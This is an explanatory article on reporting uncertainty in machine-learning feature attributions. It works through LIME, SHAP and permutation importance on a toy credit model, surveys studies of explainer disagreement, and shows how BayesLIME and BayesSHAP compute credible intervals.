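# Reporting uncertainty in feature attributions instead of a single explanation

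## What a feature attribution claims, and why one answer can mislead

A feature attribution is a number that represents how much one input, or feature, contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. In a credit model, the features might be loan size, savings and payment history. People use attributions when a model is too complicated to read directly, as most neural networks are. The procedures that compute attributions are called explainers, and LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use attributions to justify decisions, usually by presenting a short ranked list of the features that mattered most.

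Such a list can change even when nothing about the decision has changed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the case of Alice, whose loan application a credit model rejects with high confidence. The first SHAP run ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same trained model and the same application, ranks savings status, checking account status and credit history highest. Hwang and colleagues call this explanation multiplicity. If Alice wants to apply again, she might change the terms of the loan after seeing the first list, or try to raise her bank balance after seeing the second.

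Her lists concern one refusal. A regulator might instead ask how much the lender's model relies on savings across all its customers. The answer is a global importance, a number that measures how much a model relies on a feature over a whole dataset. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, pointed out that a feature can matter globally but not locally, or the reverse.

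### Computing the numbers

A toy model with two features is enough to show how the main methods work. Let its output be the predicted risk of default:

| | Good savings | Low savings |
|---|---|---|
| Small loan | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Large loan | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Alice wants a large loan and has low savings, so her predicted risk is 0.80. The two features interact, adding far more risk together than the sum of what each adds alone. Any method that gives each feature a single number has to split that joint effect somehow.

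LIME splits it by fitting a simple model, the surrogate, to the real model's behaviour near Alice. It makes altered copies of her application (perturbations), feeds them to the real model $f$, and looks for the linear model $g$ that best imitates the outputs:

$$\min_g \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,[f(z)-g(z)]^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the perturbation $z$ and the original input $x$, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight $\pi_x$ falls off with distance. LIME also limits how many features the surrogate may use. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions.

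The toy case has four possible records. If Alice's own record has weight 1, the two records with one change have weight 1/2, and the record with both changes has weight 1/4, the best-fitting surrogate has a coefficient of 0.47 for the large loan and 0.37 for low savings. It puts Alice's risk at 0.76 instead of 0.80, because no linear model can reproduce the interaction. A narrower kernel, with weights of 1, 1/10 and 1/100, gives coefficients of 0.56 and 0.46. Neither pair is wrong, because they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes.

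With a realistic number of features, LIME can't try every combination, so it samples, and its answer depends partly on which combinations it happens to draw. Suppose a very small run draws only three of the four toy records. If it misses the one with a small loan and low savings, the fit gives 0.20 to the loan and 0.50 to savings. If it misses the one with a large loan and good savings, the fit gives 0.60 to the loan and 0.10 to savings, which reverses their order. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made their method fairly robust to sampling noise. But *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows a criminal defendant's record for which LIME gives contradictory importances with 100 perturbations and with 2,000.

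SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members and the prediction as the winnings. A feature's attribution is the average change in the model's output when that feature joins a subset $S$ of the others:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

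Here $F$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep Alice's values and the rest are treated as absent. The model needs a value for every feature, so the explainer fills in the absent ones from other people's records, called the background data.

The background here is a single customer with a small loan and good savings, whose risk is 0.10. We can turn this customer into Alice by changing either the loan or the savings first. Changing the loan first adds 0.20 to the risk, and changing the savings then adds 0.50. Changing the savings first adds 0.10, and changing the loan then adds 0.60. Averaged over the two orders, the loan contributes 0.40 and the savings 0.30. These add up to 0.70, the gap between 0.10 and Alice's risk of 0.80. Averaging over orders guarantees that the contributions add up to this gap, but LIME does not.

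If the background customer instead has a large loan and good savings, the loan's attribution falls to 0 and that of savings rises to 0.50, even though Alice and the model haven't changed. The loan's attribution is 0 because the new background customer borrowed just as much as Alice. In practice the background is a sample of many records, often 100, and drawing a new sample changes the attributions. Alice's case comes from a dataset with 16 features, where an exact calculation needs 32,768 subsets per feature, so practical explainers sample the subsets too, which adds further variation.

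Permutation importance measures global importance. Shuffle one feature's values among the records, so that they no longer carry information about the outcome, and see how much worse the model predicts. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write it as a ratio of two losses:

$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means its loss doubles after the shuffle. Some analysts use the difference between the two losses instead of their ratio. Leo Breiman's original version for random forests shuffled the values once at random, while Fisher and colleagues average over every possible swap between two records.

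Suppose the lender tests the toy model on six past customers and counts any predicted risk above 0.5 as a forecast of default. Three customers had large loans and low savings, and two of them defaulted. The other three had good savings, two with large loans and one with a small loan, and all three repaid. The model gets one customer in six wrong. Giving each customer every other customer's loan size in turn makes 30 combinations with 6 errors, so the error rate is 1.2 times the original. Doing the same with savings produces 14 errors, or 2.8 times the original rate. Savings matter more globally because nearly everyone in this group took a large loan. Loan size still came out ahead for Alice in the first SHAP calculation, and both results are correct.

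Permutation importance is also specific to the model. The scikit-learn manual page *Permutation feature importance* warns that a feature of low importance to a bad model could be very important to a good one.

### How often explanations disagree

The toy numbers differ between LIME (0.47 and 0.37) and SHAP (0.40 and 0.30), though the ranking is the same. With real models the ranking often changes too. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant different top features, a different order, or opposite signs. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in the other. Almost none worried about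 differences in the sizes of the numbers, because 24 of the 25 thought sizes were not comparable between methods.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers on four datasets. They increased the number of samples until adding more made no significant difference, so sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement they found. One test used a neural network trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite order for multiple defendants. On news text, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. Images were a partial exception, because LIME and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, agreed closely when the features were large patches of the picture.

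In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, 12 of them from the earlier interviews, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Their reasons fell into three main groups: the method had better theory or was newer (33%), the explanation matched intuition (32%), or LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to settle the matter, and two proposed a measurement, such as how faithfully the explanation tracks the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% use ad hoc heuristics or don't know what to do, comes from 12 of these 14 people. The sample is small, but nothing in the answers hints at an established practice that the study missed.

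Choosing an explanation by intuition is the most worrying of these habits. Explanations are meant partly to reveal when a model makes predictions in a strange way, and keeping only the one that looks sensible discards that evidence.

### What an average hides

A more systematic remedy is to merge the explanations, either by averaging the attributions or by taking a vote across runs on which features rank highest. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) intervenes earlier, giving developers a way to control during model training how much explainers disagree. In each case, the end user receives one explanation.

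Suppose three runs give Alice's credit history attributions of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.5, where a positive number pushes towards refusal, and give her loan duration +0.07, +0.06 and +0.07. Both features average +0.07, so the merged explanation gives them equal weight. Yet duration has little effect in any run, while credit history moves the prediction by at least 0.3 in every run and only the direction changes. Credit history would probably not appear on a list of the top three features. If the runs were combined by majority vote instead, the letter would tell Alice that her credit history counted against her, because two of the three attributions are positive. It would leave out the −0.5, which is the largest of the three in size and pushes towards approval.

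Whether averaging is legitimate depends on why the numbers differ. If they are noisy estimates of one fixed quantity (same model, same explainer, background records drawn from the same population), the average is a better estimate than any single run, and it improves with more runs. It still needs a margin of error. For these three numbers, the standard error (how far the average would typically be from the true value) is about 0.28, so we can't tell whether the true value is positive or negative.

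If the numbers come from three equally accurate models (members of what Fisher and colleagues call a Rashomon set), their average doesn't describe any of the models. The lender will deploy only one, and its attribution will be +0.4, +0.3 or −0.5. Averaging LIME with SHAP has a similar flaw because the two methods measure different things.

A single answer still has advantages. It is short, and Ribeiro and colleagues argued that lay readers may be more comfortable with a small number of weighted features than with anything more detailed. Someone in Alice's position can act on three named reasons more easily than on a distribution over sixteen. The law sometimes requires reasons in this form. A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them.

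One explanation can also be enough to find a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out data. Explaining one of its predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An effect that large would very likely show up however many times the explanation was rerun. But a single run looks just as definite when the effect is small and the next run would reverse it. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the spread across runs at least once.

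### Terms for describing the spread

A credible interval is one of two kinds of range that statisticians use for an unknown value. It contains the value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior, which is an assumption about plausible values made before seeing the data. If the 95% credible interval for the attribution of Alice's loan size runs from 0.25 to 0.55, there is a 95% chance that the attribution lies in that range. Slack and colleagues, who built versions of LIME and SHAP that output such intervals, interpret them this way. The accuracy of that probability depends on how good the prior and the statistical model are.

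A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The method assigns no probability to whether any one interval contains it. People routinely read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals, which do assign that probability. The two often nearly coincide when there is plenty of data and a weak prior, so the mistake may matter little then, but they can differ a lot when there are few samples.

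Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the value it is meant to contain. An analyst with a model small enough for exact Shapley values could compute 95% intervals for 1,000 applicants and count how many contain the exact value. If 870 do, coverage is 87% and the intervals are too narrow. High coverage alone is not enough, because an interval can be too wide to be useful. For example, when the model's output is a probability, the range from −1 to +1 contains every SHAP attribution.

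The bootstrap gives a confidence interval without a formula for the error. The analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some records appear more than once and others not at all. After repeating the draw and the calculation perhaps a thousand times, the analyst takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap would do badly on the toy model's six customers, because resampling can't add variety that the original data lacks. About a third of the redrawn datasets would leave out the only customer with a small loan, and in those, shuffling loan size changes nothing.

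An interval also needs a target, which for Alice might be the attribution that SHAP would give for this model with unlimited sampling. The interval around that target can be very narrow, yet retraining the model on the same data can still move the attribution well outside it.

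## Deciding which uncertainty to report

The attribution for Alice's loan size might vary for reasons besides sampling and retraining. The spread has six main sources, and different people need to know about different ones. An analyst who writes "0.40, give or take 0.15" therefore has to decide which sources the 0.15 covers.

| Source of spread | Question | Who needs the answer | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
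| Random sampling inside the explainer | Would another run give the same result? | Anyone who gets only one run | More samples, then an interval for what remains |
| Choice of background data or settings | Compared with whom, or over how wide a neighbourhood? | The person who asked for the explanation | A separate result for each choice |
| Finite training data | Would a model trained on other past customers give this result? | Researchers who treat attributions as findings about the world | Bootstrap with retraining |
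| Choice among equally accurate models | Does the result depend on which good model the lender picked? | Regulators, and people contesting a decision | Retraining with new seeds and settings, importance ranges |
| Noisy input measurements | Would the result change if the inputs were slightly off? | Doctors, engineers and others who work with measured inputs | Reruns with realistic noise added to the inputs |
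| Choice of method | What counts as a contribution? | Whoever picks the explainer | A named method, compared with others only on equal terms |

Uncertainty from the random seed used in training counts as uncertainty about the choice of model, because each seed gives a slightly different model of about the same quality.

The lender used one particular model to refuse Alice's application. If she asks why, including the spread across other models the lender might have trained would make a fairly certain fact look doubtful, because those models played no part in the decision. But she needs to know about that spread if she plans to reapply after the lender retrains, or wants to argue that the refusal was arbitrary.

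Published intervals often cover only one of the sources of uncertainty in the table. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, measured how much repeated runs of LIME, KernelSHAP and two other explainers vary, and explicitly excluded uncertainty in the classifier. *RoSHAP* (2026) uses the bootstrap to capture randomness in the data and leaves randomness in the model to future work. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader who sees "95% interval" may well assume it covers every source.

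### What more computing can remove

Only sampling noise shrinks with more computing. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show this with a simple interval for SHAP. They compute the attribution against each background record separately, take the average $\bar\phi$, and put a margin around it:

$$\bar\phi \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of background records and $s$ is the standard deviation of the attribution across them. Halving the margin takes four times as many records. In their example, a model with five features predicts 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. With 100 background records, the interval for the hour-of-day attribution ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, it ran from 0.0 to 5.1.

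By then the average was fairly precise, but positive and negative values had cancelled out in it, as they did for Alice's credit history. Against individual records, the hour of day had the largest attribution of the five features in absolute value more than 60% of the time. Adding records makes the average more precise but doesn't reduce the differences between records.

Rerunning an explanation method does not correct a bad setting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) ran LIME 100 times on each of several points in synthetic data where the locally important features were known. For one of these points, LIME kept selecting a feature that only separated that region from others. Sampling ten times closer to the point recovered a clear signal from the right features.

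More computing also doesn't reduce the spread in attributions across models. Training a thousand models instead of ten only gives a more precise estimate of that spread. The lender could average the models' predictions and deploy the combined model. Because SHAP attributions are linear in the model, the average of the models' attributions would be correct for the combined model, but the lender would have changed the model it uses.

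Retraining with new seeds can also miss much of this spread if the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients) stays fixed. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 regularisation strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in mean accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet the gene HMGCS2 ranked among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised models.

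For neural networks, how much feature attributions differ between models depends on which part of training the analyst varies. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models with different random starting weights generally agreed less on their top features than models that differed only in the order of the training data or in dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) goes beyond retraining and compares different kinds of model that make the same predictions.

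A regulator and an applicant can see different amounts of this spread. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that attributions for single cases are at least as unstable across training seeds as global rankings. For a model $f$ and a case $x$, the variance part of the argument is

$$\operatorname{Var}_f\big(\mathbb{E}_x|\phi|\big)\le \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_f|\phi|\big]$$

Averaging attributions over cases before comparing models can only reduce the variance between models, so a global attribution may be stable while individual attributions are not. Feature rankings may not flip more often for individuals, however, because flips also depend on the gap between two features, which can be much wider for one applicant than on average.

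Noisy inputs need a different calculation. If a patient's blood pressure reading is a few points off, the explanation for the reading may differ from the explanation for the true value. Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, approximate the effect with a matrix $J$, which records how fast each attribution changes with each input. If every input has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the attributions $e$ have covariance

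$$\operatorname{Var}(e)\approx \sigma^2 JJ^{\top}$$

They checked the formula against simulated noise for five explainers, on handwritten digits and on data about cars. It worked well for some explainers. For several gradient-based ones on the digits, the simulated spread stayed equally high however small they made the noise, which the formula did not predict. The spread for LIME and KernelSHAP has a similar minimum because both sample randomly. Anyone who adds noise to the inputs and reruns either of them could be measuring mostly this sampling variation.

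### Differences that no error bar expresses

A SHAP explanation is always a comparison, so changing the background customer changed the toy model's attributions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the usual version as a set of answers to why the model gave this output rather than its average output. Merrick and Taly explained a rejected loan application by comparing it first with all applications and then with accepted ones only. The attribution for debt-to-income ratio rose from 0.00 to 0.03, and those for income and credit score each rose from 0.00 to 0.02.

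The 95% margins on these figures were at most 0.0007 either way, so sampling noise can't explain the change. Both results are correct. The ratio does little to separate this applicant from applicants in general, but rather more to separate the applicant from people who got loans. If a lender pooled the two results and reported that the ratio contributed "between 0.00 and 0.03", that would wrongly suggest a single true value in that range, which more work might find.

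Attributions also depend on how the explainer treats absent features. Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model for a removals firm that recommends every man and no woman, regardless of lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, KernelSHAP gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. The original definition of SHAP draws the absent features from people who share the applicant's other features. It gives 0.05 to each, because all the good lifters in this data are men, so knowing that someone lifts well reveals their sex. Both calculations are exact, but an auditor who wants to know which inputs the model uses should take the KernelSHAP values.

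LIME and SHAP differ for a related reason. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular explainers, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a simple model to the real one and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. The paper also contains a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the lowest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least $d$. The best explainer therefore depends on the choice of neighbourhood, unless a simple model can copy the real one exactly.

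A disagreement between two explainers may not reveal anything new about the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a four-step check. The analyst confirms that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, compares their background data and their treatment of absent features, and measures each method's sampling error against a longer run. The analyst should report a real disagreement only if all of these match.

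When nobody can say which background is right, results for several reasonable backgrounds are worth showing, each with its own label. Their range shows how sensitive the attributions are to the choice of background, but coverage does not apply to that range because there is no single value it should contain.

### Separating the explainer from the model

Hwang and colleagues, who supplied Alice's two lists, used separate random seeds for the model and the explainer. To measure variation from the explainer, they kept one trained model and explained each test case five times, drawing 100 new background records each time. To measure variation from the model, they kept the explainer's settings fixed and varied the training seed. Five explanations of a case give ten pairs to compare. The study covered four main datasets and five kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks.

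The percentages below are for FT-Transformer, one of the neural networks, with the trained model held fixed and the background records drawn at random. The last column describes the general pattern across models, which had exceptions on the two small datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs with a different top three | Larger source of spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | Model |
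| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | Model |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | Explainer |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | Explainer |

Hwang and colleagues present these percentages as the share of pairs whose distance exceeded a random baseline, which they built by mildly shuffling a common ranking. This baseline is lower than the word "random" suggests. The threshold for German Credit is 0.298, and replacing just one of the top three features gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in which features are in the top three counts as exceeding the baseline.

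On the same comparisons, the straight-line distance between the two sets of attributions exceeded its own baseline 0% of the time, after rounding. The gap between 49% and 0% is partly due to the thresholds. For Give Me Some Credit, the study's formula gives a distance threshold of about 0.125, which is high enough to miss almost any change. Explanations with randomly drawn backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from a reference that used all the training records. Even so, changes this small can alter the ranking of features whose attributions are nearly equal.

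Changes in the leading feature matter more than swaps between third and fourth place. The leading feature differed in only 4.4% of pairs of runs on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes, but in 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit. For about two in three applicants in that dataset, the five runs did not all produce the same leading feature.

Larger backgrounds reduced disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 records cut the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using all 313 training records brought it down to about zero. One run with 100 records took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor for 9,000 applicants, or roughly ten seconds each. At that rate, a lender could easily do five runs for one refusal, since they would take under a minute in total.

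Another option is to cluster the training data with K-Means and use the 100 cluster centres as the background, which greatly reduced the variation between runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those of the full-background reference in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with randomly drawn records. The decision tree is the fairest test, because some of the neural-network comparisons came from separate runs whose model outputs didn't quite match. K-Means gives stable attributions, but the cluster centres define a different comparison group, which is probably not the one the lender intended.

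A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a stable explanation either. Predictions between 0.4 and 0.6 generally had less stable explanations than those above 0.9 or below 0.1, but on Give Me Some Credit the reverse was true for several kinds of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that all the attributions are small in such cases, so slight fluctuations reorder them, but they did not measure the gaps within individual explanations. The model gave Alice, for example, a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, yet her top three features differed between every pair of the five runs, and no feature was in the top three in four or more runs. She is unusual, since the median applicant in that dataset had three features that appeared that often.

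The study does not fully separate the sources of uncertainty. Where KernelSHAP had to sample subsets of features, its seed did not control which ones it drew. This affects German Credit most, because the explainer tried at most 1,024 of the 65,536 subsets there, while on the other main datasets it could try every subset. For the two neural networks on German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs had a different top three under three of the sampling methods, even with all the training records as background.

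The researchers also varied each seed while holding the other fixed, instead of running every combination. They therefore can't say what share of the total variance comes from each source, and they don't claim that dataset size causes the pattern in the table. The pattern probably also depends on the choice of 100 background records, since a larger background reduces the explainer's contribution but not the model's. As Bensmail points out, the researchers fixed the model's settings after tuning, so their measure of model spread leaves out the choice of settings.

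### Finding the dominant source

Intervals take work to compute and test, so it makes sense to run a small pilot first.

1. Fix the question. Write down the output, the method, the background population and the treatment of absent features. If two backgrounds both seem reasonable, run the pilot for each.
2. Decide what the reader will see, such as the top three features or the sign of one attribution, and measure the spread in that.
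3. Keep the model fixed and run the explainer five times on a few dozen cases. Repeat with four times as many samples, which should halve the sampling noise.
4. Retrain at least five times with new starting weights, and explain the same cases five times with each model. Then try bootstrapped training data, and other settings that give about the same accuracy.
5. Add realistic measurement error to the inputs, after getting the explainer's own noise well below the effect of interest.
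6. Compare the variances. If sampling noise is the largest, reduce it and compare again.

The comparison needs one correction, because some of the difference between models is really explainer noise. With five independent runs per model,

$$\sigma^2_{\text{model}}\approx \operatorname{Var}(\text{model averages})-\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{explainer}}}{5}$$

Suppose the attribution for Alice's loan size has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs on the same model, and the five models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.04. The explainer's variance is then 0.0025. The model's variance is 0.0016 − 0.0005 = 0.0011, after subtracting the sampling noise left in the averages. The explainer therefore accounts for about 69% of the variance of a single run. Using four times as many samples cuts the explainer's variance to about 0.0006. The model then accounts for most of the remaining variance,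 which an interval covering only sampling would leave out.

A pilot this small can only detect large differences. With five models and roughly normal variation, the true standard deviation of the averages could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of scores for automatically written descriptions of what parts of a language model do, reports confidence intervals for each source's share of the variance. The largest source differed between models, so an analyst can't safely assume that another model's result applies to their own. On one kind of score, the choice of text corpus was the largest source for one model, at 48% of the variance (95% interval 32% to 68%), and paraphrasing was the largest for another, at 57% (38% to 80%).

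The dominant source can also vary from case to case within one model. When Madaan and colleagues reran LIME on a diabetes classifier, about 69% of the cases they sampled had almost no spread between runs, and the rest clustered around a clearly higher spread. On their synthetic dataset, only about 27% were stable. Averaging the pilot over all cases would hide this split and lead the analyst to draw extra samples for explanations that were already stable.

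## Computing credible intervals for LIME and SHAP

If sampling noise dominates in a pilot, the analyst could measure it by running the explainer many times. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Slack and colleagues built to output credible intervals, need only one run. They replace the ordinary regression in LIME and SHAP with a Bayesian one, which returns a probability distribution for each attribution instead of a single number. The 95% credible interval contains the middle 95% of this distribution.

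### The regression behind the intervals

LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear surrogate to the model's outputs. Each perturbation can be written as a vector $z$, with a 1 for every feature that keeps Alice's value and a 0 for every feature that doesn't. BayesLIME assumes that the model's output $y$ for this perturbation is

$$y=\phi^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

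The vector $\phi$ holds the attributions, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the surrogate's output and the real output. Dividing the variance by the proximity $\pi_x(z)$ gives records further from Alice larger typical errors and less weight in the regression. This fits the toy credit model reasonably well, since LIME's surrogate misses the risk by 0.04 for Alice, 0.09 for each record with one change, and 0.18 for the record with two changes.

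BayesSHAP uses the same equation with a different weight, the Shapley kernel. Sarpong and Commey give it as

$$\pi(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features kept. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all subsets with these weights returns exactly the Shapley values. The kernel has nothing to do with how well a linear surrogate fits, however. With Alice's 16 features, a subset of one feature has a weight of 0.0625 and a subset of eight has a weight of about 0.000018. Taken literally, BayesSHAP therefore assumes that the error variance is more than 3,400 times as large for the subset of eight. A real credit model has no reason to behave like that, so there is less reason to trust BayesSHAP's intervals without testing them.

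A Bayesian regression also needs priors. Slack and colleagues use

$$\phi\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\text{Inv-}\chi^2(n_0,\sigma_0^2)$$

The prior on $\phi$ is equivalent to one extra observation per feature, with a weight of 1, in which the feature had no effect. The prior on $\sigma^2$ is equivalent to $n_0$ earlier observations with an average squared error of $\sigma_0^2$. When $n_0$ is close to zero, the data almost entirely determine the estimate of the error variance.

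These priors fit the normal model so neatly that the posterior, the distribution after seeing the data, has an exact formula. Put the $N$ perturbations in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and their weights on the diagonal of a matrix $W$. With $n_0$ near zero,

$$V=(Z^{\top}WZ+I)^{-1},\qquad \hat\phi=VZ^{\top}Wy$$

$$s^2=\frac1N\left[(y-Z\hat\phi)^{\top}W(y-Z\hat\phi)+\hat\phi^{\top}\hat\phi\right]$$

Each attribution then follows a Student-t distribution with $N$ degrees of freedom, centred on $\hat\phi_i$ with scale $s\sqrt{V_{ii}}$. For a hundred or more perturbations this is nearly normal, so the 95% interval is about $\hat\phi_i\pm1.96\,s\sqrt{V_{ii}}$.

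The centre of the interval is the answer that LIME would have given anyway. For a given $\sigma^2$, the most probable $\phi$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(y-\phi^{\top}z)^2+\phi^{\top}\phi$$

The sum is LIME's weighted squared error. The added term comes from the prior and is the ridge regression penalty that LIME's standard software uses by default. KernelSHAP has no such penalty, so its attributions differ slightly from BayesSHAP's at first, but the two converge as the number of perturbations grows. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP therefore explain the model in the same way as the originals, apart from any change in how they choose perturbations.

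### Uncertain coefficients and a poor fit

The posterior gives an interval around $\hat\phi_i$, which measures uncertainty about the coefficient, and an error term with scale $s$, which measures how badly a linear surrogate fits the model near Alice. The two behave very differently as the explainer draws more perturbations.

Suppose BayesLIME queries the toy model equally often on each of its four possible records, weights them 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 as before, and treats the surrogate's intercept as another coefficient.

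| Perturbations | Attribution of the large loan | 95% credible interval | Error term $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.430 | 0.384 to 0.477 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.463 | 0.451 to 0.475 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.466 | 0.463 to 0.470 | 0.067 |

With 100 perturbations, the prior still pulls the attribution noticeably below LIME's unpenalised 0.467. By 10,000 this effect has gone and the interval is very narrow, and its width would shrink towards zero with more perturbations. The error term levels off at 0.067, because more perturbations can't remove the interaction between loan size and savings. Even at 10,000, the surrogate's estimate of Alice's risk is off by 0.04, about twelve times the distance from the interval's centre to either end.

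The interval from 0.463 to 0.470 means that more sampling would barely change LIME's estimate, but a reader who sees only the interval could easily think the explanation is accurate to two decimal places. The interval doesn't show that a linear surrogate describes the model well, and it excludes the exact SHAP value of 0.40, which measures something different about the same loan. BayesLIME already computes $s$, so reporting it beside the interval takes no extra computation.

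LIME's surrogate usually fits poorly. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), a mathematical analysis of LIME for tabular data, proves that the surrogate's local error generally stays away from zero. This can happen even when the real model is linear, partly because tabular LIME replaces a number such as income with a yes-or-no feature for whether it falls in the same band as in the example being explained.

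The two measures are nevertheless connected. A credit model always returns the same output for the same record, so there is no random noise in $y$ to average away. The coefficients vary between runs only because the surrogate doesn't fit the model exactly and each run samples a different set of errors. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows the extreme case for KernelSHAP, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. The regression then recovers the Shapley values exactly once it has enough different subsets to separate the features' contributions. In a four-feature example that a linear surrogate doesn't fit exactly, the estimates from 1,000 repeated draws at each sample size still scatter around the exact values.

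The Bayesian formula overstates the uncertainty when the explainer has evaluated every possible subset of features. A model with eight features has only 256 subsets. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, points out that SHAP values have no sampling uncertainty left at that stage. BayesSHAP would still report an interval because it treats its perturbations as draws from an infinite population. Aanes instead samples subsets without replacement and uses survey statisticians' methods for finite populations, in which the variance falls to zero when the sample is complete.

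A larger gap in practice is the uncertainty from sampling background data. A BayesSHAP interval calculated with one fixed background would miss all the variation that Hwang and colleagues found when they drew new background records for each run.

### How many more perturbations are needed

Because the interval narrows predictably, a short first run is enough to estimate how long the full run needs to be. Slack and colleagues call the answer perturbations-to-go. If each feature keeps its value in half the perturbations, its 0-or-1 indicator has a variance of 1/4, and the variance of its coefficient after $N$ perturbations is roughly

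$$\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i)\approx\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average proximity. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to a target $W$, solving for $N$ and subtracting the $S$ perturbations already drawn gives

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

Suppose 200 seed perturbations give an average weighted squared error $s^2$ of 0.01 and an average proximity of 0.5, and the analyst wants $W=0.01$ at the 95% level. The fraction is about 3,070, so the explainer needs roughly 2,870 more perturbations.

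The derivation shows that $W$ is the half-width of the interval, although Slack and colleagues call it the width. The formula sets $W$ equal to 1.96 standard deviations, which is the distance from the centre of a 95% interval to its edge. An analyst who enters 0.01 will therefore get an interval 0.02 wide, such as 0.46 to 0.48. An interval 0.01 wide requires a half-width of 0.005 and about 12,100 additional perturbations, more than four times as many.

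The Python library tint, which includes the BayesLIME regression, has code consistent with this reading. Its function for credible intervals returns the distance from the centre of the interval to its edge, and its function for perturbations-to-go divides the desired "width" by 1.96. The library does not subtract the seed perturbations, so for the example above it returns 3,070, the total for the whole run.

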